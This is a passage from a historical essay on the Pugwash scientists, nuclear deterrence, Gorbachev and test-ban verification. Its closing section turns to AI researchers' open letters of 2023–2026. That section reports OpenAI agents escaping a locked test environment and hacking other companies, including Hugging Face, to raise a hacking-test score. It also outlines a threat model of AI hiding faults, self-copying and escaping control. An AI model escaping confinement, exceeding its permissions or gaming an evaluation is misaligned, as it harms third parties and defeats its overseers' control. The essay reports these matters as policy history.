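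Disarmament threatened that bargain. Wilson's chapter "Destabilizing Disarmament" takes its title from the advisers' case against it. They argued that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build a bomb. The first country to rearm in a disarmed world would have a decisive advantage, so a crisis would start a race to rebuild. They also said that nobody could verify disarmament. Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of arms control theory, told Congress in 1969 that the decade had begun with "all the fantasy and pretense about 'general and complete disarmament'". Wilson comments that the case against disarmament was very convenient for the research organisations that the advisers represented.

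Wilson's account explains some things that the others do not. It fits the treaties, since the test ban came with a promise of well-funded weapons laboratories and the missile defence treaty still allowed research. It also suggests why arsenals grew to many times the size needed for retaliation. And it does not assume that anyone lied, because Wilson thinks some of the scientists served these interests without realising it.

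A convenient argument can still be correct. The example of the 50 hidden warheads is not false just because it suits weapons contractors, and Szilard and Blackett used the same reasoning to argue for cutting arsenals by more than nine-tenths, which no contractor wanted. To show that interests decided the matter, a historian would have to find advisers whose views followed their funding even when the arguments supported a different conclusion. Wilson's point about flexible use of the theory is evidence of this kind, and it is stronger than the fact that the advisers were paid.

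He is also writing about the American advisory elite. Wiesner, Ruina and others took its ideas to Pugwash, but Pugwash as a body had no laboratories and was usually short of money. It depended on being heard by governments. That need could make people as cautious as a need for money can, but it would have pushed them towards whatever governments were ready to discuss, including deep cuts when governments were discussing them.

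### Humanity against the nation

Buzan and Wæver's work on macrosecuritization suggests a cause that does not depend on the scientists' character. There is no world government to act on claims that humanity is in danger, so such claims usually lose to those made on behalf of a nation. Sears found that this happens especially when the great powers are rivals.

On this view, Pugwash's members, whatever their integrity, had to choose between influencing governments and appealing to common humanity. They could only affect nuclear weapons through the governments that owned them, and those governments listened to arguments about national security, so the scientists made their case in those terms. American physicists told Soviet ones that missile defences would make the Soviet Union less safe, and they dropped the appeal to common humanity because it added nothing to that argument. Deterrence fits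 this approach well, because it lets each government protect its own people with its own threats while the scientists hope that everyone benefits.

This explains the pattern better than any of the theories about scientists, and we can test it against later events. If rivalry pushed the appeal aside, the appeal should have revived when the rivalry faded.

Still, the argument inside Pugwash did not divide neatly into humanity against the nation. Krige points out that critics of nuclear weapons were not alone in having moral concerns, and that men such as Bethe and York were as anxious to prevent nuclear war as Rotblat was. People who accepted deterrence often did so for humanity's sake, because they believed it made a war that would kill millions less likely. They and Yukawa disagreed about what would keep humanity alive. The theory also has to account for the test ban, which two rival governments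 signed within a year of the Cuban crisis, partly because fallout was harming everyone.

### Could Pugwash have refused?

Defenders of Pugwash's choice to work with governments can point to the limited test ban it helped bring about, because of which children born after 1963 absorbed far less fallout. Many participants, as Krige notes, regarded deterrence as a necessary step towards eventual disarmament, so they did not think they had given up the manifesto's goal. A conference that refused to discuss deterrence would also have lost Wiesner, Kissinger, Millionshchikov and every other participant with access to a head of government.

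The last point is largely true, but people who did refuse provide some evidence. No nuclear power changed its policy after the Kyoto scientists issued their statements. Russell's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament did better for a while. In October 1960 the annual conference of the Labour Party, then in opposition, voted for Britain to give up nuclear weapons on its own. The party's leaders fought the decision and reversed it a year later. So a movement that rejected deterrence could get a hearing in a democracy by winning over voters, but it could not get one in Moscow, and its success in Britain did not last. Von Hippel told the Hiroshima meeting that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists if the public is engaged. Most of the public pressure came from people who wanted more than arms control.

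Pugwash had room for both supporters and critics of deterrence. It kept inviting the Japanese scientists and held its 1975 symposium in Japan. Kurosaki (2011), in *Japanese Scientists and Pugwash*, credits them with challenging the "intellectual hegemony" of deterrence theory within the organisation. They could speak freely, but the working groups that drafted proposals for governments started from the weapons those governments had.

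The claim that deterrence was only a stage is harder to defend, because for most of the 1960s and 1970s the people who made it produced detailed work on how to make deterrence safer and much less on how to end it. Yukawa and Tomonaga made this complaint in 1975, and by then it was fair.

### The return to abolition, 1988–1995

In 1988 Rotblat became president of Pugwash, and its annual conference met at Dagomys, on the Soviet coast of the Black Sea. The governing council issued the Dagomys Declaration, which returned to the manifesto's language about the survival of humanity. Its main new point was that damage to the global environment and mass poverty threatened civilisation, as nuclear war did. The declaration is therefore good evidence that the appeal to common humanity had revived, but weaker evidence about Pugwash's view of deterrence.

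The change on deterrence is clearer in Pugwash's 1993 study, *A Nuclear-Weapon-Free World: Desirable? Feasible?*, edited by Rotblat and the physicists Jack Steinberger and Bhalchandra Udgaonkar. Its contributors addressed the objections that arms controllers had long used to dismiss abolition, including the fear that a country might hide some bombs or secretly build new ones. In response, Rotblat proposed what he called societal verification. A treaty would require every country to pass a law giving its citizens the right and the duty to report suspected violations to an international authority, so a cheating government would have to rely on the silence of everyone who worked for it.

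Inspection by ordinary citizens would make cheating much riskier, but it would not remove the problem of the 50 hidden warheads, since a dictatorship could still frighten its citizens into silence. American writers had proposed the idea in the late 1950s, when general disarmament was on the official agenda, yet Pugwash did not publish a full study of it until 1993. This delay is awkward for Pugwash and supports Wilson's claim that accepting stability narrowed the debate, even among people who were not paid to narrow it.

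In July 1995 Pugwash held its annual conference in Hiroshima, the first in Japan (Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Interview with Michiji Konuma on holding the Pugwash Conferences*). Sawada and his colleagues persuaded participants to visit the Peace Memorial Museum. Morita reports a belief that these efforts helped to free Pugwash from the theory of deterrence and bring it back to the manifesto. They may have helped, but the study of abolition had appeared two years earlier, so Pugwash had already made most of its shift away from deterrence.

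That October the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize jointly to Rotblat and Pugwash, for efforts to diminish the part that nuclear arms played in international politics and "in the longer run, to eliminate such arms". The wording fits the view that deterrence had always been a stage on the way to abolition, and that Pugwash kept this goal for thirty years, accepted the limited progress it could get, and raised the goal again when governments might listen. Rotblat's career supports this view, since he ran the organisation through the years of arms control without ever accepting deterrence.

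The dates fit the critics' view equally well. Pugwash revived abolition as the Cold War was ending, when the idea no longer marked a western scientist as naive or a Soviet one as disloyal. We would expect this timing from both Sears's finding about rivalry and Rubinson's account of pressure. If Pugwash argued for its main aim only when doing so carried little risk, it has not shown that it could have done so at any other time.

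Even then, supporting abolition drew some criticism. *The Wall Street Journal* greeted the prize with a hostile column, and when the *Journal of Cold War Studies* published its special issue on Pugwash in 2018, the editor, Mark Kramer, used a third of his introductory note to criticise the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, which he called "deeply misguided". Pugwash has kept that goal. Jiji Press' *Scientists Call for Abolition of N-Weapons* reports that the Pugwash conference in Hiroshima, eighty years after the bombing, again called for abolition.

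## Did the appeal to common humanity ever become a government's own policy?

Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union in March 1985. Over the next four years he told audiences at home and abroad that the survival of humanity mattered more than the contest between capitalism and socialism. He rejected nuclear deterrence and stopped Soviet nuclear tests for more than eighteen months while the United States went on testing. Probably no other leader of a nuclear-armed state has come as close to adopting the scientists' appeal as policy. It is harder to tell how much scientists influenced him.

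### Nuclear winter

The Russell–Einstein Manifesto had based its warning on fallout. In December 1983 the scientists Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a study in *Science* describing a second way a nuclear war might threaten people everywhere, by changing the climate. They used computer models they had developed to study volcanic eruptions. For each imagined war, they estimated how much dust the explosions would raise and how much smoke would come from burning cities and forests, then calculated how much sunlight would still reach the ground. Sooty smoke mattered most because it absorbs sunlight high up, warming the upper air while the ground beneath cools.

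In many of the simulated wars, with explosions totalling several thousand megatons, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures dropped to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons, roughly 1 per cent of the world's stockpile, could freeze the land in summer if the bombs fell on large cities.

This strengthened the manifesto's argument. Russell had assumed that both sides would fire when he claimed that nobody could win a nuclear war. If smoke from the victim's cities could ruin the attacker's harvests, a country that struck first would suffer even without retaliation.

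The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, seasons or the warmth of the oceans, and the five scientists acknowledged that the oceans would soften the cooling. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a three-dimensional model, reported much milder effects and thought a worldwide apocalypse very unlikely. In 1990 the original five put the average midsummer drop at 10 to 20 °C over land in the northern mid-latitudes. A 2007 study by Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov, using a modern climate model, found that a full-scale war would cool the planet by an average of 7 to 8 °C for several years, because sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it above the rain. Later studies thus predicted less extreme cooling in the first weeks but a much longer episode overall. All the estimates depend on how much smoke burning cities would produce,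 which nobody can measure in advance. They make worldwide famine a serious possibility but do not establish that humanity would die out.

Each government used the finding to support its existing policy. In March 1985 the US Defense Department told Congress that the effect might be real but was very uncertain, and that it strengthened the case for deterrence and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for missile defence. Soviet officials welcomed a theory that supported their campaign against American weapons, but the Soviet stockpile kept growing.

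In December 1983 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, testified with three colleagues about nuclear winter at a forum in the US Senate. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) describes this and much of his later work. All four writers had worked with Velikhov and wrote the article as a tribute after his death, so they probably give him generous credit.

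Gorbachev told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that climate models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. But his main speech on nuclear weapons in 1987 relied on the number of weapons and the risk of accident, so nuclear winter may have influenced him less at the time than he later recalled.

### What Gorbachev said

In a speech on 27 November 1985 about his first meeting with Reagan, Gorbachev called on states to rise above narrow interests and recognise their collective responsibility for a danger to the whole human community. In February 1986 he told the Communist Party's congress that no state or group of states could solve "global problems, affecting all humanity", according to the *Summary of the political report of the CPSU Central Committee* (1986) in the Canadian Communist newspaper Tribune. He gave pollution and the exhaustion of natural resources as examples.

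Much of the congress speech used older language. Gorbachev called the United States the centre of imperialism and said that socialism, unlike capitalism, had never freely staked its future on a military solution. The CIA intelligence assessment *The 27th CPSU Congress* (April 1986) judged that the congress as a whole was "not the decisive break with the past" that some had predicted.

A year later Gorbachev sounded much more like Russell. On 16 February 1987 he told an international forum in Moscow on a nuclear-free world and the survival of mankind that with the accumulation of nuclear weapons "the human race has lost its immortality", and that a nuclear war would sweep away socialists and capitalists alike (Gorbachev, 1987, *Speech given by the General Secretary of the Central Committee*). The manifesto's resolution had asked every government to acknowledge publicly that a world war could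 not further its purposes. Gorbachev did so, saying that since Hiroshima world war had "ceased to be the continuation of policy by other means".

In the same speech Gorbachev attacked nuclear deterrence, which the manifesto had not discussed. He argued that even if deterrence worked, it could not work for ever, because more weapons, more complicated systems and more countries with bombs all increased the chance of accident, error and malice. He added that a threat works only if people believe it, so a government that relies on threats must sometimes act on them, which would make military conflict more likely over time. The first argument is close to the Kyoto scientists' warning of 1962 about war through misjudgement. The second is weaker, since the superpowers had gone forty years without using a nuclear weapon against each other, though Gorbachev could have pointed to the smaller wars that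 both had fought partly to show resolve.

In his December *Address at the United Nations*, Gorbachev (1988) told the General Assembly that "the common values of humanity must be the determining priority in international politics". He called for states to keep ideology out of their relations, but said nobody had to give up their convictions. The manifesto's signatories had likewise asked readers to set their politics aside without giving them up.

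Russell and Gorbachev disagreed most about sovereignty. The manifesto had called for limits on it, but Gorbachev told the United Nations that every nation, without exception, must be free to choose its own system without interference. His idea was more modest than Russell's, but it had large effects the following year. Communist governments fell across eastern Europe, and Soviet troops, who had invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968 over much smaller changes, stayed in their barracks.

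Gorbachev also continued to speak for the Soviet state. He told the Moscow forum that his country did not want an ounce more security than the United States but would not accept a lesser status, and that its foreign policy was "more than ever before determined by our domestic policy". He claimed that in the nuclear age the survival of the species and the interests of the Soviet state coincided. This claim made the appeal to common humanity much easier for a government to adopt.

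### The test moratorium and the American seismologists

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) called Reagan the only president to have actively opposed a complete ban. Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, proposed a way to address the long-standing problem of verifying a test ban.

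In October 1985 Velikhov attended a conference in Copenhagen on Niels Bohr's idea of an open world. He told the physicist Frank von Hippel, who had chaired the Federation of American Scientists, that his government would let foreigners set up seismometers around its main nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Disputes over foreign instruments and inspectors had helped prevent a complete test ban in 1963, and Soviet leaders had refused this kind of openness since Bohr first asked for it.

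In May 1986 Velikhov and von Hippel held a workshop in Moscow, where Cochran presented a plan for stations near the Soviet and American test sites. The Academy and the NRDC signed an agreement within days, and Velikhov urged the Americans to come in about a month. The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and borrowed most of the first instruments from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California. The team reached Moscow on 4 July and opened the first station at Karkaralinsk on 9 July. By the end of August it had three stations, each about 200 kilometres from the Soviet test site. Khrushchev had offered the same number for the whole country.

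Speed mattered because members of the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, strongly opposed opening a secret area without getting anything in return. Von Hippel and his co-writers recall that the Americans were already taking measurements by then. In July, a Soviet scientist told reporters that the government had approved the project to convince sceptics that instruments inside the country could verify a test ban (Los Angeles Times, 1986).

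The stations also helped to settle an accusation. Under a 1974 treaty, neither side was to explode more than 150 kilotons underground, and Washington said that Moscow had probably broken this limit. American seismologists estimated the size of a Soviet test from distant recordings, using what they knew about their own site in Nevada. But the rock deep beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath Semipalatinsk, so a Soviet test looked larger than an American test of the same size. Suppose the difference was 0.3 of a unit of magnitude. The Nevada formula gives

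Y(estimated) / Y(true) = 10^(0.3/0.81) ≈ 2.3

so a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 350.

Scientists could use the Kazakh stations to measure the difference. A wave weakens by the same amount whichever way it travels between two places, and the US government knew the yields of its own tests. Recording Nevada explosions in Kazakhstan therefore showed how much the signal weakened along the way. Cochran reported that the preliminary results were consistent with Soviet compliance. He also cited a 1986 calculation that 40 stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on tests above one kiloton, even if a country muffled an explosion by setting it off in a cavity. In 1958, the Geneva experts had called for four times as many stations to detect tests five times as large.

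The Reagan administration made it hard for the Soviet scientists to work in the United States. When they applied to visit the sites around the Nevada test range, officials told them they would first have to watch an American test and a demonstration of a rival method of measuring explosions that Reagan wanted the Soviet Union to accept. They refused, and officials limited them to seven days in the country. The two teams met in California and chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps. Van der Vink and Paine, who studied the test negotiations of the 1980s, argue that opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in seismic monitoring so that testing could continue.

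Soviet openness had limits too. Gorbachev told the Moscow forum that continued American testing had ended the moratorium, and his government resumed testing ten days later, on 26 February 1987. A military official then flew to each Kazakh station a few days before a test to seal the instruments, and returned the day after it. Delays in getting the team back to the sites kept the stations out of action for about half of the first two months. Cochran thought the project still served its purpose of showing that no country could test secretly, and he noted that an American environmental group was now receiving advance notice of Soviet tests.

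Gorbachev kept up the moratorium for nearly nineteen months against the wishes of people in his own military and got no matching halt. He had stopped testing for a principle that the other side did not accept, and he could not do so indefinitely. Sears's work on great-power rivalry would lead us to expect this limit on what one government could do alone.

### Sakharov at the Moscow forum

Velikhov organised the February 1987 forum, which consisted of eight parallel meetings for scientists, doctors, business people, religious leaders, retired generals and others. The preparations made it very difficult for the Politburo to keep Andrei Sakharov, the country's most famous physicist, in internal exile in Gorky. He returned to Moscow in time to take part.

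At the scientists' forum, Sakharov criticised the Soviet government's refusal to make deep cuts in nuclear weapons unless the United States kept to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Reagan's plan for a defence in space threatened to break that treaty. Reagan and Gorbachev had nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, but they failed over this point. Sakharov said the Soviet Union should drop the condition because a defence in space would be easy to get around, like the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940.

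Velikhov and the physicist Roald Sagdeev had been telling Gorbachev the same thing in private. Around 1980 Velikhov had helped review a Soviet plan for interceptors in orbit, which the reviewers rejected as too costly and too vulnerable. After Reagan's 1983 speech, Velikhov founded a committee of Soviet scientists that studied the American plan. Von Hippel and his colleagues believe that Sakharov's public argument, which nobody effectively rebutted, helped persuade the Politburo.

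The timing supports them. On 16 February Gorbachev was still telling the forum that ending the 1972 treaty would start an arms race in space. On 28 February he offered to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles in Europe. This led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which he and Reagan signed that December. But the forum cannot have been the only cause, since the party congress had made an agreement on those missiles an aim a year earlier.

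Pugwash contributed little to Sakharov's influence. Ruth Adams, an American editor who had been close to the conferences from the start, guessed in Peace Magazine's *The impact of Pugwash* that he saw them as "a compromise group". His prestige came from his weapons work and from having suffered for opposing his government.

### What Gorbachev told Rotblat

The historian Paul Rubinson also reviewed the literature on Pugwash for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, in 2019. He wrote that Pugwash's influence on Soviet policy may have peaked in the 1980s, and that Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists "were crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons". He named two of them, Velikhov and Georgi Arbatov, who had sat in on Paul Doty's study group in Moscow in 1967. Gorbachev's remark also appears on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective philanthropy, qualified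 by "reportedly".

The wording is Rubinson's, not Gorbachev's, and Rotblat had good reason to remember it warmly. Gorbachev was also likely to be polite about Pugwash when he met its president. Sandy Butcher, who has written about the history of Pugwash, similarly told Christiansen and Simonen in 2024 that "four or five of the key architects of perestroika" (Gorbachev's programme of reform) had attended Pugwash meetings (*Dialogue Across Divides*, 2025).

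Other evidence makes the claim about Velikhov believable. Gorbachev had known him since their student days and took him to London in 1984. Through Pugwash and Doty's group, Velikhov had discussed with the American physicist Richard Garwin cutting each side's arsenal to 2,000 warheads and then to 1,000. At the time, the Soviet Union had about 30,000 and the United States 20,000. This shows that an adviser Gorbachev trusted had spent years talking to Americans about very deep cuts, though it does not prove that Pugwash changed Velikhov's mind, still less Gorbachev's.

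Pugwash can claim less credit for what happened next. Its own historians and Tim Street, the secretary of British Pugwash, list the INF Treaty among the agreements it prepared the ground for, but Velikhov's main American partners after 1983 were the Federation of American Scientists and the NRDC. By then Soviet and American scientists had several ways to meet, partly because Pugwash had made such meetings normal.

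### Why did Soviet policy change?

Three explanations for the new Soviet foreign policy do not depend on scientists. The first is economic strain. Gorbachev told the 1986 congress that growth had slowed in the 1970s and that industry and agriculture had missed their targets for 1981 to 1985. "Signs of stagnation had begun to surface in the life of society," he said, in the extracts printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Highlights of Gorbachev Talk to 27th Congress*. The second is pressure from Reagan's military build-up and his plan for missile defence, but Gorbachev flatly denied at the Moscow forum that western pressure was responsible. The third, which he preferred, is that domestic reform needed calm abroad. He told the new Soviet parliament on 30 May 1989 that reform could not have gone ahead under the old foreign policy, although he also named the mortal danger of nuclear weapons as the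 main starting point of the new one.

Economic strain best explains Gorbachev's cuts in conventional forces, which cost far more than nuclear tests. In his UN speech he announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years without waiting for an agreement (Los Angeles Times, *U.N. Address*, 1988). He also promised to withdraw 5,000 tanks from eastern Europe. Western visitors had some influence on these cuts too, because advocates of purely defensive armies had explained at the Moscow forum how such cuts could make both sides safer.

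American pressure best explains the INF Treaty, since Reagan proposed abolishing intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and the Soviet Union eventually accepted. It cannot explain the test moratorium, because Washington did not want a test ban. Neither American pressure nor the need to save money explains why Gorbachev let American seismologists into Kazakhstan, since the US government had not asked for this and it saved no money. Domestic reform gave him a reason to improve relations with the West, but he could have done so in more ordinary ways, as Brezhnev had in 1972.

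It is much easier to show that the scientists shaped how Soviet policy changed than that they caused the change. Their experiment at Semipalatinsk proved that verification was possible, and Gorbachev suggested it could be a prototype for inspections under later treaties. They also supplied an argument for ignoring Reagan's missile defence, and language a Communist leader could use to justify both accepting verification and ignoring missile defence.

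Rubinson judges that the Cold War ended on terms unrelated to the scientists. This is largely right about its political end, since Pugwash participants did not cause the fall of the Berlin Wall or the breakup of the Soviet Union. It is less convincing about the arms race, where Velikhov, Sakharov and their American visitors affected particular decisions. It is also in tension with his own finding that Pugwash may have had its greatest influence on Soviet policy in these years. Both judgements can be true if the scientists shaped the weapons agreements while other forces ended the Cold War.

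### What lasted

The halt to testing has lasted longest. On 8 August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram from Kazakhstan in the House of Representatives, which voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet moratorium continued. The measure did not become law, but in 1992 Congress ordered an end to American testing by October 1996 if other countries had stopped. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. By early 2025, 178 countries had ratified it, but it is still not in force because the United States and eight others have not. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since 1996. Amramina and Pilipenko (2018), in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests*, count the joint monitoring project among the brightest pages in the history of Russian geophysics.

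Much of the disarmament has lasted too. The INF Treaty abolished a whole class of missiles. A 1990 treaty reduced the tanks and other heavy weapons of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact in Europe to the western level. In the autumn of 1991 both superpowers gave up almost all their land-based battlefield nuclear weapons. The combined American and Russian nuclear stockpile is now about an eighth of its 1986 size.

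Reagan and Gorbachev put the manifesto's main claim into official language at Geneva in November 1985, when they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence in January 2022. But a government can sincerely agree that nobody would win a nuclear war and still benefit from the fear of one. All five countries went on relying on nuclear deterrence, and in February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and used nuclear threats to protect its campaign.

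The treaties have done worse. The United States left the 1972 missile defence treaty in 2002, and the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads.

### Pugwash in 2026

After the Cold War, Pugwash turned increasingly to conflicts between smaller powers. Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, the Italian physicist who became its secretary-general in 2002, concentrated on the Middle East and South Asia, where he arranged unofficial talks on Iran's nuclear programme, Kashmir, Syria and Afghanistan. Christiansen and Simonen found that this was controversial within Pugwash because many older participants felt that East-West arms control had lost its priority.

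In April 2026 Pugwash published *The NPT at a Crossroads*, a collection of essays on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under this treaty most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five that already had them promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The members meet every few years to review progress, but they failed to agree on a final document in both 2015 and 2022. Just before the eleventh review conference, three leaders of Pugwash, Karen Hallberg, Hussain Al-Shahristani and Götz Neuneck, wrote that a good outcome was unlikely without credible steps to reduce reliance on nuclear weapons.

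The three leaders asked the five governments to repeat their 2022 statement and freeze the size of their arsenals, and asked the United States and Russia to return to verifiable limits. They also asked for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, an end to attacks on nuclear facilities under international safeguards, more time for leaders to decide in a crisis, and human control over nuclear command systems that use artificial intelligence. Most of these measures would make deterrence less dangerous without ending it. The leaders presented them as steps towards a world without nuclear weapons, much as the signatories of 1955 had described a treaty to renounce the bomb as only a first step.

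Another member of Pugwash's council, Cesar Jaramillo, was less patient. He wrote in the same collection that nuclear-armed states were following "a doctrine of indefinite deterrence", and pointed out that France had decided to increase its stockpile for the first time in decades. He asked each nuclear-armed state to commit to specific disarmament steps with dates and standard reports, so that others could tell whether it was keeping its promise. He supported measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war but warned that governments could use them as a substitute for disarmament. Yukawa and Tomonaga had given a similar warning about arms control in 1975.

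## What have AI researchers asked in humanity's name, and how have governments answered?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have been appealing to common humanity since 2023. AI systems learn from huge amounts of data to write, reason and operate computers, and some researchers think that more capable versions could kill everyone. They worry mainly about losing control of these systems. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at most intellectual work, but nobody knows how to make sure that such a system will pursue the aims its makers intended. A system that pursued other aims and was cleverer than its supervisors might hide its faults, copy itself to computers they could not reach and treat people as an obstacle, and people in the country that built it would be no safer than anyone else.

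The best-known AI companies are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (mainly through Google DeepMind) and Meta. Chinese companies are close behind. Many of the people who warn of extinction run these companies or work for them, whereas none of the signatories of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto was building bombs in 1955. The people who work in AI know the technology firsthand, but they also have a stake in how governments respond.

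### The 22-word statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a signed one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers "such as pandemics and nuclear war".

The first names on the statement were Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak more freely, and Yoshua Bengio. With Yann LeCun, they had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work that made today's systems possible. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the heads of three leading companies also signed, namely Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities signed too, but neither LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, nor any of Meta's leaders did.

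The signatories did not speak for any country, address any government or ask anyone to do anything. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that their preamble said people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks and that they wanted to "open up discussion". Their one-sentence statement was short enough for competitors and citizens of rival states to accept, but it also committed them to nothing, so three chief executives could sign it and keep working on the technology they were warning about.

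Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, called the list a "wall of shame" in a post quoted in AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning*. She thought people should worry about the harm companies were already doing in the name of AI. An American eating-disorder charity, for example, had just withdrawn a chatbot that was about to replace its helpline staff, because the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour such as severe dieting. Bender's objection is about priorities and does not show that the larger danger is unreal. But it does point to a way the statement could suit the companies, since a warning about future systems requires nothing of them today.

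### The call to prohibit superintelligence, October 2025

The Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, had organised a letter earlier in 2023 asking for a six-month pause in AI development, but the companies did not pause. On 22 October 2025 the institute called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the public strongly supported building them.

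Hinton and Bengio signed again. The organisers had looked for people who agreed on little else, much as Russell had in 1955. Steve Bannon, formerly President Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, formerly President Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, Prince Harry and Beatrice Fihn, who had led the international campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute also listed Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in Beijing, and some researchers from the leading American companies. The company executives it singled out were Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, not the three chief executives who had signed in 2023.

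The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The text supports both readings because it sets conditions for lifting the prohibition without specifying who would judge whether developers have met them. Eminent scientists such as Bengio and LeCun disagree about how dangerous AI is, so the ban might last forever or end quickly, depending on how strictly consensus is defined.

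The second condition, public support, is the most direct attempt in any of these appeals to answer the charge that a few experts cannot speak for humanity. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" and added, "We did". But the institute had polled only Americans. Of those, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the existing lack of regulation. The poll is useful evidence of American opinion, although the institute was campaigning for the result. It did not measure opinion in China or anywhere else.

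### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Nine months later, on 21 July 2026, a warning came from one of the AI companies. OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a locked test environment and reached the internet. They had then hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a test of their hacking skills. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for thousands of developers.

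A week later employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories expected AI systems to take over much of AI research. They warned that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that the world might need "the option to buy time". Because every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace.

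The AI workers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them. "They don't want a pause," he told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted to be able to arrange one later, with someone outside the companies checking that everyone complied.

The copy of the list that akrolsmir made on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of whom withheld their names. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta. Mowshowitz quotes an early count by company, which is rough because it takes the number of employees from LinkedIn.

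| Company | Signatories | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The letter had the support of many senior scientists and about one employee in 25. The low share is weak evidence of disagreement, since the count dates from the day the letter appeared and the organisers seem to have approached senior people first. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. The dissent was unusual because the signatories were asking the government to solve a problem that their employers were creating and said they could not solve alone.

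Nate Soares, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger. The letter opened by saying that AI could help create a better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares replied that engineers who feared a bridge might collapse would not begin by praising the commute. He also complained that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could mean today's security breaches to one reader and the end of humanity to another. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but defended it because it let people with different views of the danger sign.

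The 2023 signatories named extinction but asked for nothing, while the 2026 signatories asked a particular government for something specific and did not mention extinction. Some of the 2026 signatories were franker in the comments they published with their signatures. Micah Carroll of OpenAI feared that in an international race "it is likely that no nation will win, and we will all lose together", which is almost exactly the manifesto's argument.

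### Why the companies say they cannot stop alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, they end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

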